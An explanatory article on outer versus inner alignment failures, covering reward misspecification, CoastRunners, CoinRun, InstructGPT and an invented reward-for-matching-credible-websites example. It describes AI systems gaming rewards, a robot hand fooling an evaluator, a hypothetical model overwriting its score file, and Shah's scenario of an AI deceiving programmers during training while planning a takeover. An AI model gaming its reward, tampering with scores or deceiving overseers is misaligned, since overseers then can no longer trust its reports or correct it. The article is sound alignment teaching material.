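# Outer alignment failures: when the training reward differs from what the designers wanted

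## The intended goal, the training reward and what the system learns

An outer alignment failure occurs when the reward used to train an AI system measures something other than what the developers wanted, so the training teaches the wrong behaviour. Suppose a company wants a system that gives true answers, and rewards it for answers that credible-looking websites support. On questions those websites get wrong, the training rewards the false answer instead of the true one. Researchers also call this fault reward misspecification, and they call the resulting behaviour reward hacking or specification gaming. The word "outer" distinguishes these failures from inner alignment failures, in which the reward is right but the system still learns to pursue something else.

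### Learning from a score

Most of the known cases come from reinforcement learning. The system receives an input and produces an output, and a formula, a program or a person gives that output a number, called the reward. The training algorithm then slightly changes the system's internal parameters so that outputs with high rewards become more probable for similar inputs. Repeating this cycle produces a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each input.

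In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) explains the cycle with a thermostat. The input is the room's temperature, and the output is whether the heater is on or off. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many rounds, heating a cold room and leaving a warm one alone earn more reward, so the policy settles on roughly that behavior. The designers' goals affect training only through this reward. If they also care about the fuel bill, training will ignore it, because the reward has no term for fuel.

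For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is a whole response, which usually gets a single score. The training starts from a model that can already write because it has learned to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. The reward changes which responses the model is likely to give.

The reward for a thermostat can be written in one line of code, but many tasks have no reward that simple. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear which. A person can recognise a well-scrambled egg but cannot practically score every attempt when training takes hundreds or thousands of hours. Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict human judgments.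 People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The second network learned to predict their picks, and the policy was trained with those predictions as its reward while people continued to compare new clips. People judged less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people are raters and the second network is a reward model. It gives every output a number r, and the gap between two numbers fixes the predicted chance that a rater prefers one output to the other:

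P(rater prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If two options have equal numbers, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises the higher option's chance to about 73%. Chess ratings use a similar idea. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make these probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible.

OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method standard for language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they built it from GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, with a team of about 40 contractors:

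1. The contractors wrote model responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. They ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses to the same prompt. A reward model learned from these rankings, over 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning pushed the scores up. A penalty kept the policy from moving too far from where it had started.

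No human judged anything in the third step. Raters later preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert discusses it alongside a newer kind of training in which a program checks the answer, for instance to a mathematics problem. The score is the training reward whether it comes from a formula, a program, a person or a reward model, and the policy learns from nothing else in that stage.

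### Three things that can differ

In a 2024 article for BlueDot Impact, which runs a course on AI alignment, Adam Jones uses a company's share price to distinguish the intended goal, the training reward and what the system learns to pursue, which are easy to confuse. The company's owner wants it to be valuable. Training needs something it can score, so the owner picks the share price. The trained system may pursue a third thing, such as news articles reporting that the share price has gone up. Jones labels these X, X′ and X″.

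Outer misalignment is a gap between the intended goal (X) and the training reward (X′). In Jones's example, the system hacks the stock exchange and drives the price up, which earns full reward but leaves the company worth no more than before. Inner misalignment is a gap between X′ and what the system learns (X″), as when the system hires journalists to report a rise that never happened. Jones's version of this second case is slightly off because he has the system rewarded in training for the articles themselves, which would make them the training reward. The example would work if the reward followed the share price and favourable articles happened to appear after every rise.

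Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the two terms in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They use "base objective" for the criterion by which training selects one possible system over another. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected reward. The outer alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between the base objective and the programmers' intended goal. The inner alignment problem concerns trained systems that themselves search through possible outputs or plans for those that do well by some criterion represented inside the system. Training produces this criterion, and no programmer writes it. They call it the "mesa-objective" (from a Greek word for "below"), and the inner alignment problem is to eliminate the gap between it and the base objective. That problem is called "inner" because the gap is wholly inside the machine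 learning system, whereas the outer gap is between the system and the people outside it.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates an inner failure with a maze. The reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. A policy that heads for doors therefore earns the same reward in training as one that heads for red things. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the trained system may go to the red objects. This is an inner failure because the reward matched what the designers wanted.

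Hubinger and colleagues used "inner" only for systems that carry out a search of their own, which many trained systems may not do. Jones uses the word more widely, for any gap between the reward and what a system appears to be pursuing. The wider use is more practical when people can observe only behaviour. Researchers still disagree about how to classify some failures.

### A boat that did not finish the race

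The best-known outer alignment failure occurred when OpenAI trained a system to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the failure.

OpenAI wanted the system to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, which is what most human players would take to be the goal of the game. It rewarded the system with the game's own points. CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that a player's points would reflect how well the player raced, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for comparing learning systems on racing games.

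The trained boat found an isolated lagoon with three targets. It turned in a large circle there, knocking the targets over again and again, and timed its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was 20% higher than human players' and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

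The policy scored very well on the training reward, so there is no sign of an inner failure. The only gap is between earning points and racing. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 such cases, which they attribute to a misspecified task rather than to any flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a result like this counts as a success if the purpose is only to test whether an algorithm can find high-scoring behaviour. It is a failure if someone wants the boat to race.

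### Why designers use proxies

Points in CoastRunners were a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of the intended goal because the two usually go together. The game supplied a score but no measure of good racing, and most designers are in a similar position. OpenAI wrote that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants, so developers end up with "imperfect but easily measured proxies", and that this often works well.

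The plainest reason for training on a proxy is cost. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, human judgement was available and reasonably good, but the researchers could not afford enough of it. They made the method affordable by using a reward model as a proxy for the raters.

Designers also leave much of what they want unsaid, often because it never occurs to them to say it. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block sits on top of another but also when it lies upside down on the table, and the arm learned to flip the block over. A fuller reward would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Anyone asked to stack two blocks assumes both. It is easy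 to leave out such an assumption even when the task is stacking Lego, and a request like "give useful advice" depends on far more of them.

Sometimes the right score depends on facts that do not exist yet. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked their raters whether an output was potentially harmful. They dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would later use the text. A toxic paragraph does harm in a chatbot but may be useful to someone building a filter for toxic language. The raters instead marked narrower things, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Honesty was hard to score for a different reason, which is that it requires comparing what a model states with what it believes, and nobody could observe its beliefs. The team measured truthfulness instead, using two tests that by their own account cover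 only a small part of what the word means.

A human rater's verdict is also a proxy, so using raters does not remove the problem. InstructGPT's raters had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the user intended. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some of the raters predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time. Raters also see only what is on the screen. Krakovna and colleagues report that in one of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the evaluator. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that training against some proxy is unavoidable for current language models, because people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and properties such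 as truthfulness are hard to define with a simple algorithm.

### A flaw in the set-up

A reward can be wrong before any system has trained on it. Wang and colleagues define a training reward as misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. If the designers prefer answer A to answer B but the reward scores B higher, the reward is misspecified, regardless of what any system does. When OpenAI chose points as the reward in CoastRunners, the lagoon was already worth more than the finish line, whether or not a boat ever found it.

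Whether a flawed reward leads to bad behaviour depends partly on how good the learning algorithm is. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the one the designers intended, while a poorer algorithm misses it and ends up closer to what they wanted. Good behaviour from a weak system is therefore poor evidence that its reward is sound.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. If policies may choose among actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is unhackable only in the trivial case where one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. For practical purposes, almost any proxy therefore allows some change in policy that raises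 the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

That describes only what is possible, and training may never make the harmful change. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, treats a growing gap between proxy and target as something to measure case by case, since results on the target can improve, stay the same or get worse as the proxy rises. InstructGPT is an example where they improved. Its raters put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about", as Ouyang and colleagues wrote. The developers therefore knew that the training reward and the intended goal differed on paper. The trained model still made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text (21% of the time against 41%), though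 the written demonstrations may explain part of the improvement.

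## The credible-websites example, step by step

The company in the opening example wants true answers but has to reward a proxy, because nobody can score truth directly. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how to build and regulate AI systems that avoid falsehoods, points out that no one knows everything that is true, so any method of judging truth will make some errors. The company therefore lists credible websites, such as encyclopaedias, health services and scientific bodies, and rewards an answer if those sites support it. The example is invented and doesn't describe any particular company's training.

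The choice is reasonable because the text a language model first learns from includes common misconceptions. Evans and colleagues report that GPT-3 said smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck and people typically use 10% of their brains. Good reference sites reject both beliefs, so a reward for agreeing with those sites would push the model away from such misconceptions.

The reward also makes grading easier, because a rater who knows no medicine can still compare an answer with a health service's page. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton explains the motivation for WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that looked up sources on the web, and argues that references made better checks of factual accuracy possible. Evans and colleagues also list retrieval from reliable sources among the ways to make a system more truthful, but add that this shifts much of the problem to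 building those sources.

### The same reward for a weak and a strong model

All the numbers in this example are invented. The company has 1,000 questions, each with one right answer. The websites are right on 940 of them and wrong on 60. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the sites' answer and 0 otherwise. Before this training, a weak model gets 700 questions right and a strong model gets 980 right. Suppose the training works perfectly, so that both models give the sites' answer every time.

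Both models now give 940 true answers, the same number the sites get right. The weak model has gained 240 and the strong model has lost 40. The training helps any model that starts below 940 and harms any model that starts above it. The reward rises to 1,000 for both models.

To see why training would move the strong model away from true answers, suppose its 20 errors and the sites' 60 errors fall on different questions.

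| Questions | Sites' answer | Strong model's own answer | Reward for its own answers | Reward for copying the sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 920 | right | right | 920 | 920 |
| 60 | wrong | right | 0 | 60 |
| 20 | right | wrong | 0 | 20 |
| 1,000 in total | 940 right | 980 right | 920 | 1,000 |

Copying the sites earns 80 more points than answering from knowledge. Of those, 20 come from correcting the model's mistakes, as the company hoped. The other 60 come from replacing true answers with false ones. The training algorithm treats all 80 changes alike, because each raises the reward by 1. Even a system that gave 1,000 true answers would earn only 940 points, 60 less than a system that copies.

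If the strong model copies the sites, it gives 40 fewer true answers, however the errors overlap. If its 20 errors were all among the sites' 60, and it gave the same false answers as the sites, its own answers would earn 960 points. Copying would still earn 1,000, and all 40 extra points would come from false answers it would not otherwise have given.

### How the flaw stays hidden

The company could easily miss this. After training, the two models give identical answers, so testing those answers can't reveal that one model used to do better. If the company grades the answers against a key compiled from the same websites, both models score 100%.

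An independent check by experts would help, but only if the company compared the results with the model's performance before training. In a random sample of 100 answers, the experts would find, on average, about 30 errors from the untrained weak model and about six after training. The company would rightly conclude that the reward works. If it then used the same reward on the strong model, the average would rise from two errors to six, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample of that size. The reward does net harm only when the model knows more than the websites.

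The harm also depends on whether the model can predict the sites' mistakes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about an evaluator who sometimes makes mistakes during training and rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. If a system can learn how those mistakes come about, then every "robustly capable" system, meaning one that earns the highest possible reward under any change in conditions, will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own.

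In the websites example, the system can easily learn the mistakes because it can read the sites. If a clerk had instead mistyped 60 entries in the answer key at random, the system could not tell which questions were affected, so the true answer to each question would still be the most likely to be marked correct.

The theorem describes an ideal learner, and real training may fall well short of that. There is some evidence that larger models are better at picking up a pattern of mistakes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites experiments in which the prompt contained falsely labeled examples. Smaller models commonly ignored the labels, while larger ones detected the consistent error and produced more falsehoods. Because those errors were in the prompt rather than in a training reward, the experiments show only that larger models have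 the ability the strong model would need.

### Truthfulness and honesty

The strong model's false answers differ from ordinary mistakes because the model had the right answer before training. Evans and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty, which people often confuse. A system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer more precisely as the one that the system itself considers most probable, given what it has observed.

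Before training, the strong model gave its own best answer every time, so all 1,000 answers were honest and 980 were true. Suppose training changes what the model states but not what it believes. It now gives 940 true answers and 920 honest ones. The model believes the other 80 answers are false. Of those, 60 are false and 20 are true, so the 20 are truthful but dishonest.

The weak model can end up in a better position with the same answers. If it reads the websites and comes to believe them, its 60 false answers are honest mistakes.

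Evans and colleagues call a statement a "negligent falsehood" if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. A falsehood is not negligent if the system had good reasons to believe its source. This would excuse the weak model's falsehoods but not the strong one's. But Evans and colleagues want evaluators to judge feasibility by what AI systems of the time can do, since companies could otherwise escape blame by deploying weak systems. Once strong models are common, the weak model's errors might count as negligent too. Hilton uses the term to separate alignment failures from capability failures. A model that states a falsehood it could have avoided is a clear case of misalignment, while other falsehoods are more likely to come from a lack of ability.

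Rewarding honesty as well may not fix the example. InstructGPT's developers could not observe their model's beliefs, and Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether a system like GPT-3 has any. They also describe a less obvious danger, which they call strategic delusion. If training rewards a model both for matching the sites and for stating only what it believes, the model can do both by coming to believe the sites' 60 errors. It would then be fully honest but would have lost the knowledge that made it better than the websites.

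Partly for this reason, Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard, although someone then has to judge what is true. The choice between truthfulness and honesty matters less for a system with enough information and ability. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, such a system's honest answers are exactly the true ones.

### Deferring to better-informed sources

Sensible people look things up on good websites and usually believe them, so calling the same behaviour a failure in a machine may seem odd.

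Deferring to the websites is an excellent policy for a weak model that would get only 700 of the questions right on its own. Whether deferring helps depends on which is right more often when the model and the websites disagree. Suppose the weak model is right on 10 of the 60 questions the websites get wrong. It is then right on 690 of the 940 they get right, and wrong on the other 250. So when only one of them is right, it is the websites 250 times and the model 10 times. The strong model disagrees with the websites on 80 questions and is right on 60 of them.

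Friedl and colleagues use the discovery of Neptune to illustrate how one observer can come to know more than others. Astronomers had calculated the planet's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In September 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. Until that night, the calculated position was a good answer to the question of where Neptune was. The next morning, Galle would have been wrong to give that answer, but a reward for agreeing with published sources would have favoured it.

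The strong model should still take the websites into account. When its errors don't overlap with theirs, either the model or the sites will be right on any given question, so a system that always knew which to trust would give 1,000 true answers. That would be better epistemic practice than copying the sites or relying on memory alone, but it would earn 60 fewer points than copying.

Reporting a source's claim is also different from asserting it. "The main health sites recommend this treatment" can be true even if the treatment does not work. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a paper on how language models handle documents that contradict their training, similarly argues that a model should follow the document when the task is to answer from it, but resist it when the task is to answer from the model's own knowledge. A system that disagrees with the websites can give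 their answer, explain that it disagrees, and express suitable doubt. Evans and colleagues would allow even a very unorthodox claim on those terms, but the company's reward gives no credit for the explanation.

Some current models defer to a source even when they can answer correctly without it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports tests on trivia questions that models had already answered correctly. Researchers added a note that a "verified source" gave a different, wrong answer. In seven of eight models, this turned between 45% and 88% of the correct answers into wrong ones, and the effect grew with the apparent authority of the source. Older results point the other way. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that seven models ignored altered documents about 47% of the time. *Three Regimes* argues that such studies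 don't contradict each other because they put models in different situations. Together, the results show that a model that can answer correctly won't always do so, but they don't show that a reward for agreeing with credible sources caused the deference.

The better argument for the company's reward is that the designers cannot easily tell a model that knows more than the websites from one that is confidently wrong. Evans and colleagues describe the dilemma for any evaluator who understands a topic less well than the system does. Penalising claims that the evaluator cannot verify denies users the benefit of the system's better understanding, but accepting those claims lets the system lie freely.

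The company might reasonably decide to lose 40 true answers rather than trust the model over the websites. In 2021, Evans and colleagues considered this a future problem because groups of human experts could still outperform AI on almost all questions, though they expected that to change topic by topic. The case for deferring to the websites is therefore strongest while the model is wrong in most disagreements, and it weakens as the model improves.

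### Three gaps between the reward and the truth

So far the example has assumed that the company knows which websites are reliable and can tell exactly which answers they support. In practice, people or other models have to judge both, and a system can earn reward from their mistakes as well as the websites'.

**Truth and what credible sites publish.** The strong model lost 40 true answers because what credible sites publish can differ from what is true. A system that maximises the reward will repeat any error that the sites share. Requiring several sites to agree will not help much if they all took the claim from the same place. Sites can also lag behind the truth when knowledge is changing quickly. Evans and colleagues give the example of the claim, in mid-2020, that COVID-19 is airborne, which a public health agency might have found hard to verify. A system that made this claim before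 the listed websites accepted it would have earned no reward for being right.

Suppose the company has no fixed list of websites and asks raters whether each source looks credible. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that a plain specialist page is right 98% of the time but raters accept it only 80% of the time, while a polished general site is right 90% of the time and raters accept it 95% of the time. A system that maximises reward will cite the polished site, because the reward depends only on whether raters accept the source.

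This can harm a weak model too. If the most impressive sites are right on only 600 of the 1,000 questions, copying them reduces the weak model's true answers from 700 to 600. The weak model benefits from training only if the sources are better informed than it is, and raters may choose sources that are not.

Using a language model as the grader might not close the gap. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) finds that when sources conflict, 13 language models rank their credibility very consistently, but that repeating a claim from low-credibility sources can reverse the models' preference for more credible ones. The paper tested how models answer questions, not how they grade others' answers. If this weakness carried over to grading, a system could earn reward by citing several poor pages that repeat one another.

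An answer can cite a reliable source that doesn't support its claim. For example, it might claim that a certain painkiller is safe to take with alcohol and link to a reliable hospital's page about the painkiller, even though the page doesn't mention alcohol. A hurried rater may see a respectable link on the right subject and accept the answer. If the grader checks only that a link exists and leads to a reputable site, the system can earn full reward for any claim by attaching a respectable but irrelevant link, even if the linked site contains no errors.

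More careful grading can narrow this gap. If the company required a passage that directly states the claim, and paid raters to read it, the painkiller answer would no longer earn reward. The strong model's 60 new falsehoods still would, because the websites do support the false answers to those questions.

In related examples, the reward comes directly from a person's judgment rather than through websites. The BlueDot Impact article describes companies that want truthful answers but train on human ratings. People tend to give high ratings to things that "sound correct", so the training encourages plausible falsehoods, including made-up citations. Ngo and colleagues consider supervisors who regularly give rewards based on false beliefs. A system trained this way might learn the goal of being "maximally convincing to humans", since this would earn more reward than telling the truth.

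*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical system with superhuman knowledge of whether to abolish the minimum wage. The system gives politicians arguments that fit the prevailing ideology instead of reporting what it believes. The essay describes this behaviour as plausible, not certain. In all these cases, the evaluator's opinion replaces the websites' contents, and the system's knowledge matters only as far as the evaluator can recognise it.

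### Questions with no good source

The example also includes 100 questions that none of the credible websites covers. The strong model may be able to answer some of them correctly, but it has no source to support its answers. Under the company's rule, an unsupported true answer, a false answer and "I don't know" all earn 0, so training with a perfect grader would not favour any of them over the others.

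Suppose instead that the grader is imperfect and accepts a confident answer with a vaguely relevant link 5% of the time. Answering all 100 questions this way would earn 5 points on average, while admitting ignorance would still earn nothing. Guessing is the better policy whenever the chance of acceptance is above zero. A commenter on *steve2152's shortform*, a discussion thread on the AI Alignment Forum, suggests that giving zero reward to both wrong solutions and "I don't know" could partly explain why models lie. This is a conjecture, and the comment does not establish that any developers train their models with such a reward.

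Imitating human text does not teach a model when to admit ignorance either. Evans and colleagues note that people write "I don't know" about things people do not know, which are not the same as the things GPT-3 does not know.

The obvious remedy is to give some reward for "I don't know". If it earns 0.3, the system does better by guessing only when the grader is more than 30% likely to accept the answer. But the grader may accept false answers, so a system that is good at finding impressive links will still guess. If "I don't know" earned 1, the same as a supported answer, a system could get full marks by never answering anything. Evans and colleagues similarly note that, under their definitions, a system that makes no statements is perfectly truthful and honest. They therefore want developers to aim for usefulness as well, which means that the company must also decide how many false answers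 it will accept in exchange for a useful one.

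## How outer misalignment is told apart from inner misalignment

When a trained system behaves badly, its developers need to know whether the reward was wrong or the system learned the wrong thing from a sound reward. The 2019 definitions compare the reward first with the designers' intentions and then with what the system pursues, but they don't explain how to make those comparisons for a particular failure. Researchers have since proposed several tests, which give the same results in simple cases but different results in some important ones.

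The tests apply only to systems that are still competent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of ability. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it got round the obstacles as well as before but followed the partner from one penalty to the next. This is misalignment, because the agent was competently pursuing the wrong goal.

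### Three tests

Richard Ngo compares several definitions in a post called *Outer vs inner misalignment*. Rohin Shah, the first author of the spheres paper, made a similar comparison in January 2023. Between them they describe three tests:

1. By objective: apply the original training reward to the bad behaviour. If the behaviour would score highly, the failure is outer. If it would score badly, the failure is inner.
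2. By generalisation: look only at the feedback the system actually received in training. If some of it was wrong, the failure is outer. If all of it was right and the system still behaves badly in new situations, the failure is inner.
3. By cause: ask what mainly produced the misbehaviour. If incorrect training rewards did, the failure is outer. If the system's inductive biases did, it is inner. Inductive biases are the tendencies of a network and its learning algorithm to settle on one rule when several rules fit the training equally well.

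To make the test by cause more precise, Ngo suggests asking how much the developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and clearly inner if the system would have gone wrong under almost any rewards. Most cases will fall in between, because rewards and biases both contribute to everything a trained system does.

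Ngo also applies this test to a system's goals instead of its behaviour. He defines a goal as an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates closely with how highly the system values those outcomes. This version of the test is closer to what worries people about advanced AI, but harder to use, because researchers would have to find such representations inside the network. He notes that nobody knew whether GPT-3 estimated the value of different outcomes at all.

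### CoinRun, a clear inner failure

The standard example of an inner failure comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a system with a reward of 10 for getting the coin and 0 for everything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

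The researchers then put the coin in random places. The system still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. It had apparently learned to move right, which earned the same reward in training as going for the coin.

This failure counts as inner misalignment on all three tests. The original reward gives nothing for running past the coin. Every reward in training was correct, because the system received it only for reaching the coin. Rescoring the training levels would not have helped, since moving right led to the coin in all of them. The boat in CoastRunners is a case of outer misalignment. Circling the lagoon scored highly on the original reward, the training feedback encouraged it, and a reward for finishing the race would probably have prevented it.

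Success rates in CoinRun can mislead, because a character running right will often hit the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels of the usual kind got the coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

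Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, and they define it formally. Let τ be the record of what a system does in a new setting. They compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The upper line gives the probability of that behaviour from an agent pursuing some reward R, averaged over possible rewards weighted by each one's prior plausibility, η(R). The lower line gives its probability under a "device", a policy d that nobody has optimised for anything, averaged in the same way. A system shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new setting and its behaviour is, on average, more probable under the agent formula. A character that jumps at random fits the device formula well enough, while one that clears every obstacle on the way to the far wall looks much more like an agent rewarded for getting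 there. Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a small grid world, but the calculation is impractical for large networks if it requires training an agent for every candidate reward.

Shah and colleagues extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must be capable of doing what the designers intended in the new setting. Otherwise, its failure might just be due to a lack of ability.

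The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also uses CoinRun to illustrate goal misgeneralisation. Its rough equivalent of the term "outer misalignment" is "goal misspecification".

### Four versions of the websites example

The tests are easier to compare using four versions of the example in which a company wants true answers. In each, the deployed system gives users false answers.

- **A. The training rewards false answers.** The company scores answers by whether they match the credible websites, and the 60 questions those sites get wrong are in the training set. The system learns the false answers and repeats them to users.
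- **B. The websites' errors appear only after deployment.** The scoring rule is the same, but the company happens to train only on the 940 questions the sites get right. The system learns to copy the sites, and then a user asks one of the other 60.
- **C. The system learns a style.** Expert raters score every answer for truth and never make a mistake. The system learns to write whatever sounds like a credible website. On the training topics, text of that kind comes out true. On an obscure topic after deployment, the system produces something that reads like an encyclopaedia entry and is false.
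- **D. The system alters its scores.** It gains access to the file where the company records the scores and changes each 0 to a 1.

| Version | By objective | By generalisation | By cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: false answers rewarded in training | outer | outer | outer |
| B: sites' errors appear only after deployment | outer | inner | inner |
| C: system learned a credible style | inner | inner | inner |
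| D: system altered its scores | unclear | unclear | unclear |

Version A counts as outer misalignment on every test. The scoring rule favours the false answers, the system received that mistaken feedback 60 times, and correcting those 60 rewards would have removed the incentive to give false answers.

Version C is an inner alignment failure for the same reasons as CoinRun. The raters would mark the false encyclopaedia entry as wrong if they saw it, and they made no mistakes in training. Better rewards could not have distinguished knowing the truth from sounding like a good website, because both produced the same answers on the training topics.

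The tests give different results for version B. The failure is outer by objective, because the company's rule rewards agreement with the websites and so would give the false answer full marks. But it is inner by generalisation, because every answer rewarded in training was true.

The test by cause also classifies this failure as inner. Suppose the company had scored answers for truth itself. On those 940 questions, the true answer and the sites' answer were always the same, so every reward would have been the same and the training would have produced the same system. The system never received the reward that the company's rule would have given on the other 60 questions, so that reward had no effect on what it learned. It seems odd to blame a failure on a flaw in the reward that made no difference to the training. But the flaw is real, and it will cause trouble as soon as someone adds those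 60 questions to the training set.

In version D, it isn't clear what counts as the reward. The file contains a high score, but the company's scoring rule would have produced a low one. If the system tampers with the file during training, the training algorithm receives false scores even though the grader has made no mistake. A better scoring rule would not help, because the system could overwrite its results too. Ngo concludes that neither label seems quite right and puts such cases in a third category, "tampering failures".

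He doesn't expect tampering to be a main reason why systems learn bad goals. He argues that interfering with the physical machinery of reward is complicated enough that only an already misaligned system would be likely to do it. He makes an exception for manipulating human supervisors, which could count as tampering, but he thinks developers can usually treat it like other misbehaviour.

In *Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of future AI that would learn much like a brain, doesn't put reward tampering in a separate category. He treats a system's seizing control of its own reward signal as a special case of specification gaming, which would make it outer misalignment. But when he explains inner misalignment in the same post, he uses a plan to edit the reward function as an example of something later rewards would come too late to correct. Both descriptions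 make sense, because a system might tamper with its reward after earning reward for doing so, or because it already had some other goal.

### Shah's quiz

CoinRun is easy to classify partly because its reward is a short piece of code, and everyone agrees what reward that code would return in a new level. For many other tasks, it is less certain what the reward would be in a new situation.

Even a simple reward can leave it unclear what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained a system to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes containing a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour, which the training had not settled. Ngo warns that outer and inner misalignment become harder to tell apart as the new setting moves further from training, because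 there are then many reasonable ways to extend the original reward. He adds that this is true even when people give the reward.

InstructGPT raises the same difficulty with human raters. Its developers wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training contained few harmful requests, so that "provide an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. If so, the failure is inner. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first during training, and might well have preferred the detailed advice. In that case the feedback was at fault, and the failure is outer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some raters would have rewarded such answers and others penalised them, and Shah and colleagues left the question open.

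Shah invented two scenarios to test how consistently researchers use the terms. In the first, a company trains an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a body of code. The system gets a reward for each one that programmers judge useful and merge. Their judgements are always correct during training. After deployment, the system builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging useless pull requests.

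The second scenario is the same, except that the system noticed it was being trained and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah put these scenarios to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. A majority called the first one outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second one inner. These answers are inconsistent, because the second scenario is the first with more information. If the version with the secret plan is clearly inner, the version that leaves the system's thinking unspecified is at most ambiguous, not clearly outer.

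A researcher who thought a secret plan unlikely given the first scenario could defend "outer" as the most probable diagnosis. Shah considered this but expected most people to find the secret plan reasonably likely. He suspected that respondents were going by how he told the story, since an account of the training process sounds outer and an account of what the system was thinking sounds inner. They may also have been treating any deliberate deception as inner. He asked few people, and many of them quickly changed their minds after discussing it, so the quiz is better evidence of loose first impressions than of a settled disagreement.

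Careful definitions don't all give the same answers either. Under the test by objective, the answer depends on how one describes the reward. If the reward was for usefulness as judged by a programmer, the farms would score badly, so the failure is inner. If it was for whatever makes a programmer click "merge", they would score well, so the failure is outer. Nothing that happened in training distinguishes the two descriptions, because the programmers merged only useful code.

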